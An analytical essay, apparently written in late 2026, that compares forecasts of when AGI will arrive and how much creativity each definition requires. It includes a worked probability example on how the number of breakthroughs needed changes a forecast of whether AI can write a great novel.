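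These numbers are still rough. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job, yet the 2024 respondents put full automation 56 years after HLMI. Portfolio reports that the reason for the difference is unclear, though the wording of the questions may be part of it. If wording can move a date by half a century, the 12-year gap between the forecasts for a novel and for HLMI is not strong evidence of what respondents believe.

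The milestones also set a standard below the best human creativity. Sales depend on fame and marketing as well as quality, and many bestsellers are conventional. A machine that could write a bestseller would match working professionals in one kind of fiction, but not necessarily the best living novelists.

### Current dates for AGI and what they include

Forecasts of AGI differ in what they require of it and in their dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and others, along with superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests). Its latest AGI dates come from a survey in April and May 2026, published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The website Metaculus combines predictions from volunteers.

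The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when two kinds of AI system will arrive. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

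Scott Alexander gives his own forecast dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, and the Anthropic researcher Tao Lin describes a personal forecast in People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*.

| Forecaster | Date | Required system | Does it include creativity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if AGI arrives before 2100 | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Yes, at a high professional level |
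| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | Passes a long Turing test, an exam, a programming test and a model-building test | Not directly |
| Lifland and colleagues | Likely 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Only in AI research |
| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Yes, by implication |
| Hassabis | About 2030 | All human cognitive abilities | Yes, including invention |
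| Alexander | 50% by 2034 | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Not necessarily |
| Lin | End of 2027 | Matches or beats the best experts in almost every field | Yes |

Two of these forecasts could come true without a machine that writes well. Alexander's AGI could fail at a tenth of knowledge-work jobs and still qualify, and novelists, composers and theoretical physicists hold far less than a tenth of those jobs. A system could also pass Metaculus's tests by conversing like an ordinary person, answering exam questions, writing programs and assembling a model car. A judge in the Turing test might ask for a poem, but the system wouldn't need to write a good one, because most people can't.

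Hassabis's definition demands the most creativity, because his two tests require transformational creativity as well as professional work. Yet his date is earlier than that of the panel, whose definition requires only that AI outperform 90% of professionals. The definitions therefore cannot explain the whole spread of dates, and the forecasters must also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

The panel's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. The median expert gives about an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so the forecast implies roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050.

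The same panel also considered a "rapid" scenario for AI progress, in which machines can write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize by 2030. Early reports said that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance. A commenter on *introducing leap the longitudinal expert ai panel* says the institute corrected this after a critic, titotal, objected. The panelists had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to actual progress. If every panelist were sure that progress would be fairly fast and that 23% of the panel would call it rapid, the forecast would be 23% even if none of them expected a prize-worthy novel.

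Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make the prediction precise enough to test, and considers it unlikely to come true.

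By late November 2026, AI systems had produced the predicted theorems but not the predicted novels. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, but also calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. That judgment is one blogger's opinion, and it fits poorly with the fine-tuned models that beat trained writers at short passages. But nobody has reported a comparable success with a whole novel.

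### The November updates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved later and then earlier. *AI 2027* put the decisive advances in 2027. The project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) moved the full automation of programming three to five years later. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the model's typical dates as May 2031 for that step and July 2034 for superintelligence. An August 2026 update from the project made the dates only slightly earlier. Then, within three months, Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027, thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

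The main cause was a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They had put the chance of this below 4% even in their most aggressive earlier forecast.

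There are reasons for caution about this update. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, so outsiders cannot check it. thezvi thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts depend on benchmarks with clear right answers. He cites OpenAI and Google data showing much weaker performance on the messier work people do inside those companies, and argues that the gap is growing.

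Naam's objection matters even more for the arts. METR's estimate covers "well-specified tasks", and writing a great novel is a very poorly specified one. Faster progress at programming, even at double the rate, may therefore be weak evidence of faster progress at fiction. The forecast could still apply to fiction if automated researchers quickly found whatever methods are missing. That might happen, but it adds another uncertain step, and novels would take a long time to judge even if the research were fast.

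AI researchers remain divided on whether any new idea is necessary. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Yet 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% of respondents must have held both majority views. The sample was small, but it shows that people can believe a breakthrough is necessary without believing AGI is far off.

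### How the number of breakthroughs changes a forecast

Whether an advance needs one breakthrough or two can greatly change a forecast, but the difference is easy to overlook. Suppose someone wants to estimate the probability that a machine will write a novel within five years that critics rank with the best of its decade. The numbers in this example are invented.

There is a 40% chance that no breakthrough is necessary, and in that case a 70% chance of success within five years. In the remaining 60% of cases, success comes as soon as enough breakthroughs have arrived. Each year brings a breakthrough with a probability of 10%, and never more than one. If $P$ is the probability that enough of them arrive in time, the overall chance of success is

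$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times P = 0.28 + 0.6P$$

If one breakthrough is enough, failure requires five years in a row without any:

$$P_1 = 1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

If two are necessary, five years with exactly one breakthrough also end in failure. The single breakthrough could come in any of the five years, so

$$P_2 = 1 - 0.9^5 - 5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.08$$

| Breakthroughs needed, if any | Chance that enough arrive in five years | Overall chance of success |
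|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 53% |
| Two | 8% | 33% |
| Three | 1% | 29% |

Two people could agree on every other number and still reach 53% and 33%, which fall on either side of even odds. If they publish only their totals, readers may assume that they disagree about how fast research is moving. People with very different views can also reach the same total. Someone who thinks two breakthroughs are necessary would also arrive at 53% if each year had a 27% chance of bringing one.

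The same news should also affect their forecasts differently. Suppose a breakthrough arrives in the first year, and both people are considering only the cases where one is necessary. The first person now expects success at once. The second thinks another breakthrough is still needed, and the probability of one in the remaining four years is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%.

Faster research would raise both probabilities without removing the difference between them. If automated researchers raised the chance of a breakthrough to 30% a year, the totals would be 78% for one breakthrough and 56% for two. The assumption that success follows immediately is also optimistic. Seven years passed between the transformer and the first prominent reasoning model, and much of that time went into engineering and scaling.

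Hassabis's "one or two" breakthroughs therefore covers a wide range of probabilities. If one and two were equally likely, the overall probability in this example would be 43%. The AI Impacts surveys do not resolve this uncertainty either, because a median date combines the answers of people who expect no breakthrough with those of people who expect several.

### Why breakthroughs are hard to date

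Forecasters can extend a trend in computing power or test scores, but they have very few past breakthroughs from which to estimate a rate. If we count the transformer and reasoning models as the only two in the ten years from 2017 to 2026, a standard 95% range for the rate runs from about one every 40 years to seven a decade. That range easily includes the 10% a year in the example, but it also includes rates that would completely change the result. Starting the count in the year of the transformer also biases the estimate upwards.

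People often fail to recognise a breakthrough when it arrives. The editor 一色 had followed deep learning for years, and he admits that he first thought the excitement about ChatGPT was overdone because it looked like an extension of existing technology. He soon saw it as a turning point, and he doubts that a simulation can predict the month of the next one. Even a correct forecast may be hard to confirm, since its deadline may pass before anyone can tell whether the event has happened.

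Forecasters also face an obstacle like the one Deutsch saw for programmers, since a detailed prediction of a new idea would already contain the idea. They can still estimate how often new ideas appear in a field, as insurers estimate how often houses burn down without knowing which ones will. But insurers have records of thousands of fires, while forecasters have no comparable records for the breakthrough predicted in premise 4, which would be the first of its kind.
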